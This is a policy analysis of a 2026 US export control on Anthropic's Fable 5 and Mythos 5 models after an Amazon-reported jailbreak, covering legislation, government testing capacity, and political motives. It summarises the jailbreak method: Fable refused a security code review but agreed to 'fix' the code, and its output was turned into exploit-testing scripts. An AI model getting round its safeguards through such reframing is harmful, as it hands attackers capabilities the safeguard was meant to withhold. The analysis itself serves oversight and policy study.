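In October the administration created the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It will carry out a White House accord with six AI companies, and Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). The Force began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline and told laboratories to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a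 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). If the 120 days started then, they will end in February 2027. Industry standards might be useful, but they would not limit Commerce's power to send another letter.

### Bills that would put the power in a statute

Rozenshtein argues that if the federal government wants to switch models on and off, Congress has to set standards and a process. Amodei had called for something similar shortly before the June letter. He wanted the government to be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protections against political favouritism. Members of Congress and Anthropic have since proposed several versions of such a power.

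| Proposal | Who would decide | When they could act |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, introduced in June | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | If a model's development, deployment or internal use presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September | A new federal AI department | Before anyone develops or distributes certain advanced models |
| Anthropic's draft bill, reported in November | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | If a model poses a near-term risk of mass harm |
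| American AI Security Act, November | The NSA, under regulations written by Commerce | Before a covered model's first release, or its deployment after substantial changes |

The FRONTIER Act would also require incident reports and independent audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further than a law replacing is-informed letters would. It would permanently ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some offenders, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

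Anthropic's draft bill defines mass harm as more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the harm must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Registered outside evaluators would have 72 hours to notify Commerce of an imminent risk. Under the draft, Commerce could have stopped Fable 5 in June only by persuading a judge that the model posed such a risk, and the public evidence about Amazon's technique would not have been nearly enough.

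Anthropic would benefit from a high threshold, since it would be one of the companies the law regulates. Requiring a judge's approval is a good idea regardless, because judges can hear urgent applications within hours and review classified evidence in private. The threshold is more debatable. If criminals were using a model to attack one small hospital after another, Commerce might struggle to show that the expected harm was large enough until many patients had already suffered.

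The American AI Security Act, sponsored by Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would require a review before release. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers. A developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. That deadline protects developers from an agency that never decides. However, Amazon's researchers found their technique after Fable's launch, when the review would already have been over. Congress would need to add a procedure for flaws discovered after release.

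Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in September Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without its Republican author, Jay Obernolte. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January but will be well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

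A power to block a model's deployment would apply to both Americans and foreigners, so it would suit jailbreaks and criminal misuse better than an export control does. But if Congress left ECRA as it is, Commerce could still send an is-informed letter whenever it found the new procedure too slow or the threshold too high. Anthropic's draft deals with this by requiring Commerce to go to court and barring other federal agencies from suspending a model. Congress could instead keep the letters for emergencies and make each one expire after two weeks unless a judge extended it.

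## Getting technical knowledge into the decision

An official who can cut off a model within hours needs to learn just as quickly what a reported flaw allows people to do. In June, senior officials had about a day between Amazon's warning and Lutnick's letter. But they could draw on a government testing body, earlier tests of the same model and Amazon's report, so they may have been well informed even though they decided quickly.

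### What officials could have known by Friday evening

Before the launch, Anthropic worked with the US government and AISI to try to break Fable's safeguards, according to a company statement quoted by ClearanceJobs. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and that its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. The article concludes that this work had little influence. Citing Politico, it lists officials who discussed the response: Bessent, Lutnick, Cairncross, Kessler and three White House aides. None of them ran a testing body. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, three days after the order.

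Officials could also have read Anthropic's system card, which listed several weaknesses that AISI had found. They already had reason to think that someone could get past the safeguards, so the useful question was whether Amazon's technique was worse than the known ones. No public evidence shows that anyone in government made that comparison before Friday evening.

Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives the most detailed outside description of Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, the firm's founder, wrote it after Anthropic sent her a copy of the report. She writes that the researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on open-source programs with publicly known flaws and on new code with deliberately planted ones. They asked the models to review the code for security issues, which Fable refused to do, and then to fix it, which Fable did. The researchers then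 turned the output into scripts that test the repairs, which took several manual steps.

The planted flaws make this a better test because they are new, whereas a model may have already seen famous flaws in its training data. It matters more that the researchers included Opus. If Moussouris is right, the report already covered a model that the government left unrestricted, so officials could have begun a comparison without running their own tests. She does not say how well Opus did.

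Moussouris concluded that the technique was ordinary defensive work. Anthropic chose her as a reader, which is a reason for some caution, although she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee on information systems, so the department already had access to a suitable outside expert, but she says she got the report from Anthropic.

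### CAISI's job and its means

Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he asked CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified tests of AI abilities that might threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. He also expected it to work with the intelligence agencies and with BIS, so testers had at least a formal route to the officials who run export controls. But Transformer points out that neither the government nor the developers have to act on CAISI's findings.

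CAISI signed its latest agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The agreements allow testing on classified systems, and specialists from other agencies can take part.

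Developers often remove some or all of the safeguards from the models they give CAISI. To judge a jailbreak, testers also need the version that customers use.

CAISI has very little money for this work. It received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts the 2026 figure at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year loan. A bill from Representative Obernolte would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year, but he thinks it will eventually need closer to $100 million. Kratsios told a House hearing that it is hard to recruit testers who could earn much more at a private company.

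Its leadership has also been unstable. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director in April. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that it did so after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him and left after three months. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that by November the centre still had no permanent head, had been renamed to include "Super Intelligence", and had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that this would let politics influence its findings, while others thought it might bring the centre more attention and money.

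According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, days after Trump signed his executive order of 2 June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Gizmodo names Cairncross as one of those officials. In July, CAISI still published an assessment of GLM-5.2 and a joint report with AISI on Kimi K3, both Chinese models that anyone can download. It does not seem to have published anything similar on Fable 5 or Mythos 5, so outsiders cannot read the government's tests of the two models it restricted.

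Members of both parties have complained. Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 30 June, the day Lutnick lifted the controls (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August, Democratic representative Khanna (2026) objected that CAISI's reports on Chinese models reportedly no longer covered their use to manipulate content.

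### The British institute and the intelligence agencies

AISI cannot block a model either, but it has a much larger budget than CAISI. The Associated Press puts it at about eight times CAISI's $10 million, and Transformer puts it at almost six times CAISI's $15 million, which includes the loan. Both comparisons imply a budget of between $80 million and $90 million. Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, and that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

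Transformer also found that Anthropic's system card for Fable and Mythos and OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 both list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may report flaws privately, so this doesn't show which of the two finds more. But outsiders can check AISI's claims against later tests, which they can't do with any findings CAISI keeps private.

The June executive order gave the NSA, not CAISI, the job of deciding which models count as frontier models. According to Gizmodo, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that some officials believe the order assigned a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. There is a good reason to involve the NSA, though, because it probably knows which tools foreign intelligence services already have, and so whether a jailbreak would give them anything new. It may also know Anthropic's models well. Jacob Krell,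 the security specialist who called Amazon's technique a code review, told ClearanceJobs that the NSA had obtained an exemption to keep using Mythos, but he did not say how he knew.

The NSA's work is mostly secret, so outsiders would have even less chance of finding its mistakes. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that officials should explain such decisions in public. CAISI and the NSA could also divide the work, with CAISI reproducing the jailbreak and trying it on other models while the NSA judged in private what a foreign service would gain. CAISI's agreements with developers already seem to allow this.

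### What Kessler told Congress

On 14 July, Kessler asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a larger budget. His prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), did not mention the Anthropic order. It requested 370 more enforcement posts and 38 posts for engineers and technical experts to support enforcement. The extra $11.7 million for the technical posts is more than CAISI's whole annual appropriation.

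Members asked Kessler about the order anyway. Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether it had resulted from Jassy's warning to the White House. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler would not confirm the warning and said the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of another part of the Commerce Department, and named CAISI. He also said that an is-informed letter, unlike a licence application, does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

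Kessler told the committee which body assesses models, but in S&P Global's account he did not say that CAISI had assessed Fable before 12 June or had recommended a restriction. The omission is significant because Anthropic says CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. Anthropic gave no date for the tests, and CAISI does not appear to have described them itself.

If Kessler and Anthropic are both right, there are at least three ways it could have happened:

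- CAISI tested the old safeguards before the order and thought well of them, but the people making the decision did not know or did not agree.
- CAISI tested the old safeguards only during the negotiations, so the government restricted Fable before it knew how strong they were.
- CAISI's earlier evaluation covered the model without safeguards and found it very dangerous, and officials assumed that a jailbreak exposed all of that danger.

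The last of these fits Kessler's phrase about "dissemination" and CAISI's practice of testing models without safeguards. It also fits the government's claim, as described in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), that the jailbreak gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. At least some of the analysis seems to have come late. Gold quotes Lutnick as saying, when he lifted the controls, that the department had worked with Anthropic over the previous two weeks to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

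Another explanation for the order is distrust of Anthropic, which has little to do with testing. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that two days after the order, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities and said it had damaged the government's trust. Distrust can be a legitimate reason to act, for example if a company refuses to repair a serious flaw, but officials still have to establish that the flaw is serious.

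Kessler's point about interagency review is easier to defend. An emergency letter would lose its value if three other departments could each delay it for weeks. But the Energy Department's laboratories know a great deal about weapons and computing, and asking them for an opinion within a day would not give them a veto. Kessler told the committee that the order was a step towards objective standards across government. He said of public rules for the whole industry, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

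### The control on "intrusion software"

Export officials had run into trouble with security research before. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries to coordinate export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. In December 2013 its members added controls related to "intrusion software", mainly to stop companies from selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents and journalists.

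The definition covered software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. The software also had to be able to extract or alter data, or to change a program's normal path so that the program ran instructions from outside. This describes phone spyware fairly well, but it also describes many of the small demonstrations that researchers send to software companies to prove that a flaw is real. The drafters had defined the software by how it works, and attackers and defenders often use code that works the same way.

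The members controlled the tools for generating, operating and delivering intrusion software, and the "technology" for developing it, but not the software itself. Exempting the software was supposed to protect researchers, but an explanation of how an exploit works can count as technology. Suppose a researcher in Boston found a flaw in a German company's program. Under a literal reading, emailing the company a full explanation could be an export to Germany, and discussing it with an Indian colleague at the next desk could be a deemed export to India.

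BIS published a draft of the American version in May 2015. It would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, with a presumption of denial for products that included or supported exploits for flaws unknown to the software's maker. BIS received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google wrote that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. BIS did not put the draft into force, and American negotiators went back to the other members to change the text.

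Moussouris was on the US technical expert group for those negotiations. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. They also narrowed the part about operating intrusion software so that it covered only tools for commanding and controlling that software. In October 2021, almost eight years after the original decision, BIS published US rules based on the new text.

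Moussouris argues that restricting Fable and Mythos repeated the mistake, since it hindered defenders and did nothing to stop attackers. The comparison fits Amazon's technique well, because that technique began with a request to repair code. It fits Mythos 5 as a whole less well, because a model that can find and exploit flaws very quickly may be closer to the spyware the drafters wanted to control than to a researcher's email. A foreign intelligence service might also gain a lot from such a model.

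In 2015, BIS asked for comments before anyone had to comply with the American rule, so critics could point out the problem in time, but in June 2026 critics could do so only after the models were offline.

### Signs of weak technical judgement

A jailbreak that gets one blocked request past a model's safeguards may not work on others. A user who gets Fable to fix a program, for example, has not necessarily found a way to get ransomware. Officials who treat every jailbreak as a total failure assume otherwise. Testers can check by trying the same technique on increasingly dangerous requests and recording where it stops working. In their public case, administration officials never said where Amazon's technique stopped working.

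It is also a bad sign if nobody has tried the request on weaker models. In an open letter, security experts wrote that GPT-5.5, several Claude models and Chinese models could reproduce the reported results, according to CyberScoop. They noted that Commerce had not restricted OpenAI's Daybreak, which they considered similar. Moussouris says her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's report, so their letter is better evidence about this kind of task than about the particular results. Anthropic's later tests provided some of the missing evidence. Officials may still have reason to restrict only the strongest model because of its other capabilities, but then they need evidence about those capabilities.

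Distinguishing code review from an attack takes more expertise. Suppose a program crashes when somebody enters a name longer than 256 characters. A programmer fixes it by limiting the length, then tests the fix with a script that enters 300 characters. The script is harmless to the fixed program but crashes every copy that still has the flaw. So when Moussouris writes about scripts that test patches and Anthropic writes about code that demonstrates an exploit, they may be describing the same output. An official should ask whether the code only crashes the program or gives the attacker control of the machine, whether it works against a defended system, and how much of the work an expert had to do by hand.

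The nationality rule did not account for what a provider can know about its users. An internet address gives a rough location, not a citizenship, so an American student in Paris looks foreign and a French nurse in Ohio looks American. Noelle Murata of the security firm Xcape told ClearanceJobs that geographic blocking cannot satisfy a rule based on citizenship. Anthropic could have asked users for passports, as banks do, but it could not have done so for hundreds of millions of people by Friday evening. Its engineers could have explained this in a five-minute call. The order may have been a mistake, or officials may have known that Anthropic could obey it only by shutting the models down and issued it for that reason. According to the source at the company, officials had asked earlier that day for both models to be taken down.

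Officials showed better judgement over the following weeks. They met Anthropic's technical staff, CAISI tested the new classifier, and Lutnick restored access for known organisations before lifting the controls for everyone. The 2017 correction to the Wassenaar text also came after governments brought in people who find and repair vulnerabilities for a living.

### Acting on secret or incomplete evidence

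The administration may have had evidence it could not publish. The NSA might, for example, have intercepted messages showing that a foreign service had found the same technique and was using it on harder targets. The danger could then have been real even if Amazon's examples were trivial, and Anthropic would not have known. Publishing the evidence would have shown the foreign service how the NSA intercepted the messages.

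Officials also can't always wait until they are sure. Suppose they think a jailbreak has a 5 per cent chance of leading to $1 billion of damage within a week, and that switching the model off for that week would cost its users $20 million. The expected damage is $50 million, so they should switch it off if doing so would prevent most of the damage. If two days of tests then reduce the chance to 0.5 per cent, the expected damage falls to $5 million and they should switch it back on.

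This argument justifies acting on Friday much better than it justifies an eighteen-day restriction. Amazon had already written down the prompts, and a competent team could probably have repeated them in a few hours. If officials thought the flaw was serious, part of the delay was unavoidable, because Anthropic needed time to train a classifier. But officials could have found out over the weekend whether the flaw was serious enough to keep the model offline during that time.

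Officials can also keep a proper record when the evidence is secret. They can put intercepted messages in a classified annex and show it to members of Congress with the right clearance. Somebody independent has to read it, because outsiders cannot tell a strong secret case from an empty one. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), a letter to Lutnick six days after the order, four House members offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary.

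### What a sound record would contain

The four members, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions. They asked which technical evaluations he had relied on, who had prepared them, and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. They also asked whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and what would end the restriction. A good record should cover much the same things.

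| Part of the record | What it should contain | What is public about June |
|---|---|---|
| Written findings | The prompts, the model version, the number of attempts, the human help and the harm expected, dated before the decision | Descriptions by Anthropic and Moussouris, but none by the government |
| Reproduction | The same result from a second team, using the version that customers have | Anthropic's account of CAISI's tests, without dates |
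| Comparison models | Results for weaker and open-weight models on the same tasks | Anthropic's results, without the number of attempts |
| The developer's answer | Its written reply, and the officials' reasons for accepting or rejecting it | Anthropic's public statements, but no detailed official response |

The number of attempts matters because a weaker model may succeed only occasionally. A model with a 45 per cent chance of solving a task on each independent attempt would fail five times in a row about 5 per cent of the time. Five failures are therefore weak evidence that the model can't do the task. After 30 failures, a success rate much above 10 per cent becomes unlikely. An attacker can try 30 times, so an official should not call an ability unique to one model just because another model failed a handful of attempts.

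Each model should also get the same hints and tools. If an expert guides Fable through ten steps but gives a weaker model only the first prompt, the comparison will exaggerate what Fable adds. If the testers show only the weaker model the exact line that contains the flaw, the comparison will make Fable look less dangerous than it is.

A developer knows how its classifiers work and can search its logs for other people using the technique. In June, the developer could also have warned that a ban on foreign nationals would cut off Americans. Developers have an interest in playing down flaws, so officials should check their answers like any other claim. A developer could send a short reply within a few hours, and an emergency letter could require a full one within several days.

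After the developer fixes the flaw, officials could publish an unclassified summary that omits any prompts that still work on other models. Officials would then have an earlier case to compare with the next jailbreak a company reports to the White House.

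## Telling security reasons from other motives

Lutnick has not published the evidence behind the June order, and officials rarely admit to motives other than security, so outsiders have to judge his reasons mostly from what the government did before and after the order. Hiding a motive is a practical problem as well as a moral one, because if a government restricts a model for one purpose and cites another, nobody can tell when the restriction has achieved its purpose.

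### What else a government might want

An export control can bring in money. In March 2026 the US Commerce Department was considering a rule that would require anyone planning a cluster of at least 200,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in one country to invest in American AI infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. Recent licences for the United Arab Emirates already required a dollar of such investment for every dollar the country spent on its own data centres. The proposal also included security conditions, such as possible inspections, but the investment requirement would not itself make the chips harder to smuggle.

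Governments also use controls to bargain with each other. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes China's catalogue of restricted technologies in recent years as a list of things the rest of the world depends on China to produce. A country that can withhold such things can offer access to them in return for concessions.

An official can use a control, or just the threat of one, as leverage over a company. The Next Web (2026) reported that by late June, AI companies feared the White House might retaliate with export controls if they lobbied too hard for clear rules. An administration may also impose controls for domestic political reasons, such as to look tough after a scandal or to hurt a company its supporters dislike.

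Some officials may simply want fewer foreigners in American laboratories. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration exempted most controls on emerging technology from the deemed-export rules because it worried about the effect on American business. Lutnick's first letter had no such exemption. But there is no public evidence that he wanted to exclude foreign engineers, and two weeks after the letter he let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again.

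Any of these motives can exist alongside a real threat. A health inspector with a grudge against a restaurant may still find rats there, and its customers should still want it closed. But the grudge may affect whether she inspects the restaurant next door, or how long she keeps the first one shut. Whether the threat is real is therefore a separate question from whether another motive has distorted the response.

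American judges ask a similar question when a company says the government punished it for its speech. Once the company shows that its speech was a substantial motive, the government has to show that it would have done the same anyway. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied this rule in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, where it was not enough for the government to show that it *could* have made the same decision.

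### Five tests

Outsiders cannot read officials' minds, but they can ask five questions about what officials do.

- **Does the government treat like cases alike?** If two models can do the same harm and officials restrict only one, they need a reason that concerns the danger. Weaker safeguards would be a good reason, and disliking the chief executive would not.
- **Does the measure fit the stated harm?** A control should affect the people who might cause the harm and leave most others alone.
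- **Does it change with new evidence?** If officials are worried about a flaw, they should lift the control soon after someone repairs it.
- **Does the government publish its reasons?** Officials sometimes have to keep evidence secret, but they can usually say what kind of harm they fear and what would end the control.
- **Who gains?** Almost every control benefits somebody, so this is the weakest test. It is mainly useful for deciding where to look for other evidence.

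Failing a test does not prove a bad motive. Officials in a hurry can write a badly fitting control in good faith, or restrict one model because they have not had time to examine the others.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

People who suspect that the June order was a punishment usually point to a dispute that began in autumn 2025. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those as well. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security, designating it a supply-chain risk and barring it from defence work. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act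 to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later, Hegseth accused it of "arrogance" and announced the designation. The Pentagon's written justification came afterwards, in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March by Emil Michael, its under secretary in charge of technology. One of his reasons was that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

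Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It won in California on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its only remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was that it didn't trust the company.

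On 25 September, the DC Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's concerns. He wrote that Anthropic could train its restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon reasonably feared that a defence system using it might "fail to engage". In his view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI policy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage.

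The judges disagreed partly because the cases involve different statutes. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the statute in the California case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers manipulation of a product by "any person", even without bad intent. But the judges also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), an account of the July hearing in California, mentions a defence bill in Congress that would forbid such a designation when a domestic company merely declines contract terms.

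Neither court ruled on the June order, which came from a different department under a different law. But some of the same people were involved in both disputes. Bessent, who received Amazon's warning in June, had announced in March that the Treasury, on Trump's instructions, was ending its use of Anthropic's products. Relations had improved somewhat by April, when Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. According to news reports at the time, the NSA and NASA had begun using the model.

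### Applying the tests to the June order

The June order does badly on equal treatment. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber skills, and GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout. Just Security noted that this unexplained difference was leading some to suspect that the government was targeting Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute.

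But two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. This is good evidence that officials were worried about powerful models in general. Still, OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an export control after its own. Officials can reply that they had made requests of Anthropic too. One called the controls "a last resort" after hours of begging, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. If so, the main difference may be that OpenAI agreed, which would fit both a real concern about safety and a policy of punishing companies that refuse.

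The order was also poorly matched to its stated harm, since it covered citizens of allied countries and exempted Americans. It is hard to infer a motive from this mismatch, because haste or a poor understanding of the technology could explain it just as well.

The early withdrawal of the controls is the best evidence in the government's favour. Anthropic trained a new classifier, CAISI tested it, and Lutnick lifted the controls after eighteen days. An administration that mainly wanted to hurt the company could have kept them much longer. But Anthropic also made commitments that went well beyond the repair, including computing power for government research. Both the repair and the commitments were in place by 30 June, so the date does not show which mattered more to Lutnick.

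He published no detailed reasons when he imposed the controls or when he lifted them. The controls may have helped Anthropic's competitors for a few weeks, including Amazon, whose report started the affair. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA, 2026) notes that Amazon is both a rival of Anthropic and an investor in it. The investment gives Amazon a good reason not to want Anthropic harmed. *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (Axios, 2026) describes how the order conflicted with Trump's programme to sell complete American AI systems to allies. Officials who accept such a conflict with their own policy probably believe they have a serious reason, although people also do this when they are angry.

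Hegseth's reaction looks damning at first. He celebrated the order and wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out "forever". But he had been fighting the company for months and would probably have welcomed any bad news about it. Suppose someone starts with even odds that the order was a punishment or a genuine security measure. They think Hegseth would have celebrated with a probability of 95 per cent in the first case and 80 per cent in the second. After reading his post, they should put the probability of punishment at

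0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54 per cent.

So the comment should change their mind only slightly. A message in which Lutnick discussed the Pentagon dispute before sending the letter would be far stronger evidence, but no such message is public.

The public evidence suggests that officials were genuinely worried about the jailbreak and that their distrust of Anthropic made them act more harshly. IAPP cites a Politico report that officials felt Amazon's findings gave them "proof" of a danger, and Lawrence quotes an official who blamed Anthropic's "recklessness". It is much less clear whether they would have sent the same letter to a company they liked. To find out, we would need a case in which such a company refused a similar request, and none has come to light.

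Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) argues that the government wants unrestricted use of advanced AI for itself while limiting what others, especially foreigners, can use. On this view, which does not depend on personal hostility, Anthropic came into conflict with the government twice because the Pentagon disliked its restrictions and officials wanted to keep one of its products from foreigners.

### Michael's statement on uncooperative laboratories

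Michael's comments in October made it more plausible that leverage played a part. By then he was also a vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, responsible for the government's relationship with AI laboratories. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that when an interviewer asked him whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep labs in line, he said they were. He cited the June order as an example of the government's readiness to act, saying that Anthropic refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours.

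Emil Michael's statement can be read in two ways. He may have meant that the government will restrict a dangerous model if its developer refuses to make it safe, which would be reasonable if officials had good evidence of the danger. But The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* summarised his position more broadly, as a vow to use controls to check companies' behaviour if they do not cooperate with the government. A company might refuse to cooperate by rejecting a military contract or declining to hand over computing power, and neither refusal makes its model more dangerous in foreign hands.

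The distinction also matters legally. One of the grounds in Lutnick's June letter requires a risk of diversion to military-intelligence users. Leaving a serious flaw open may increase that risk, so a company's refusal to repair one is relevant to this ground in a way that its refusal to sign a contract is not.

Michael works for the Pentagon, and Commerce sent the letter, so his account does not prove what Lutnick was thinking. It also does not fit easily with his views in September, when he opposed regulating AI before release and preferred to hold companies responsible when their products fail, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. An export control imposed after a jailbreak can fit that preference. But a standing threat of export controls affects what companies do before a release, much as regulation would, and nobody has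 published the rules.

Threats are also harder to judge than orders. If a laboratory gives in after a phone call, courts and reporters have no letter to examine, and outsiders may never learn what officials asked for.

### The 2025 rule and its withdrawal

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 does much better on most of the tests. BIS published its reasons, and the control on weights applied to any developer whose closed model exceeded the threshold. The threshold would have risen as open models improved, so BIS had built in a response to new evidence. The rule also required guards and secure servers, which fitted BIS's stated concern about theft.

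The rule's treatment of countries was more questionable. It sorted more than 100 countries into tiers, and ABC News reported the European Commission's complaint that it would give dozens "second-tier status". Companies based in the United States and 18 allies got easier terms, which gave them a potential advantage over competitors based elsewhere. But Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, all opposed the rule, so BIS is unlikely to have written it as a favour to big American technology companies, although Biden's officials openly wanted to preserve an American lead.

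The government openly gave mostly commercial and diplomatic reasons for dropping the AI Diffusion Rule. *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (Swanson, 2025) lists them as the burden on industry, tension with trading partners and harm to American innovation. The government did not claim that the threat had shrunk. A year later the same administration restricted two models far more severely than the rule would have, although the rule concerned copies of weights and the June order also stopped people from using the models.

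### Selling chips to China

Washington later approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, according to Lawfare. That approval is hard to reconcile with the view that computing power is America's main advantage. In testimony to the Senate banking committee, Feith (2026) cited an estimate that American production in 2026 would equal about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, or 43 to 111 times Huawei's 62,000 to 160,000. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a House committee that selling China the most advanced AI chips was like "selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China*, 2026).

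Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued for selling to China. According to *How America Lost Its Most Important Defense Tech Habit* (Barry, 2026), he said China already has enough computing power to do whatever it intends, so a few more sales would not change the strategic balance. Huang also compared AI to a five-layer cake and argued that ceding any layer to China would be industrial suicide. He had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and NPR reports that he personally lobbied Trump to loosen the restrictions.

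There is also a security argument for the chip sales that does not depend on Nvidia's profits. Chinese companies that rely on American chips have less reason to buy Chinese ones, which could slow the growth of a Chinese chip industry. Beijing seems to take this possibility seriously, since it tried to steer demand to domestic chips by discouraging its laboratories from buying the H200. Whether the benefit outweighs the help to Chinese AI developers is a matter of judgement. A government that accepts this argument should still explain why it considers a hospital in Toronto too risky a customer for Fable but lets a company in Shanghai buy the chips to train a competitor.

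### The November rule and the Nvidia scandal

BIS released its rule on renting chips days after Huang resigned. His resignation followed reports that he had had a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singaporean data-centre company Megaspeed, whom US intelligence officials suspected of working for China. The two Huangs are not related. NPR said that it had not independently verified the claims and that it was not known whether she had influenced his lobbying. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

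The scandal probably affected the timing. NPR reports that the administration had previously resisted further rules on foreign access to AI technology, and *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Lutnick was expected to testify to Congress about the scandal, so a new rule was politically useful. BIS also made the unusual statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which, as WilmerHale points out, suggests a disagreement inside the government.

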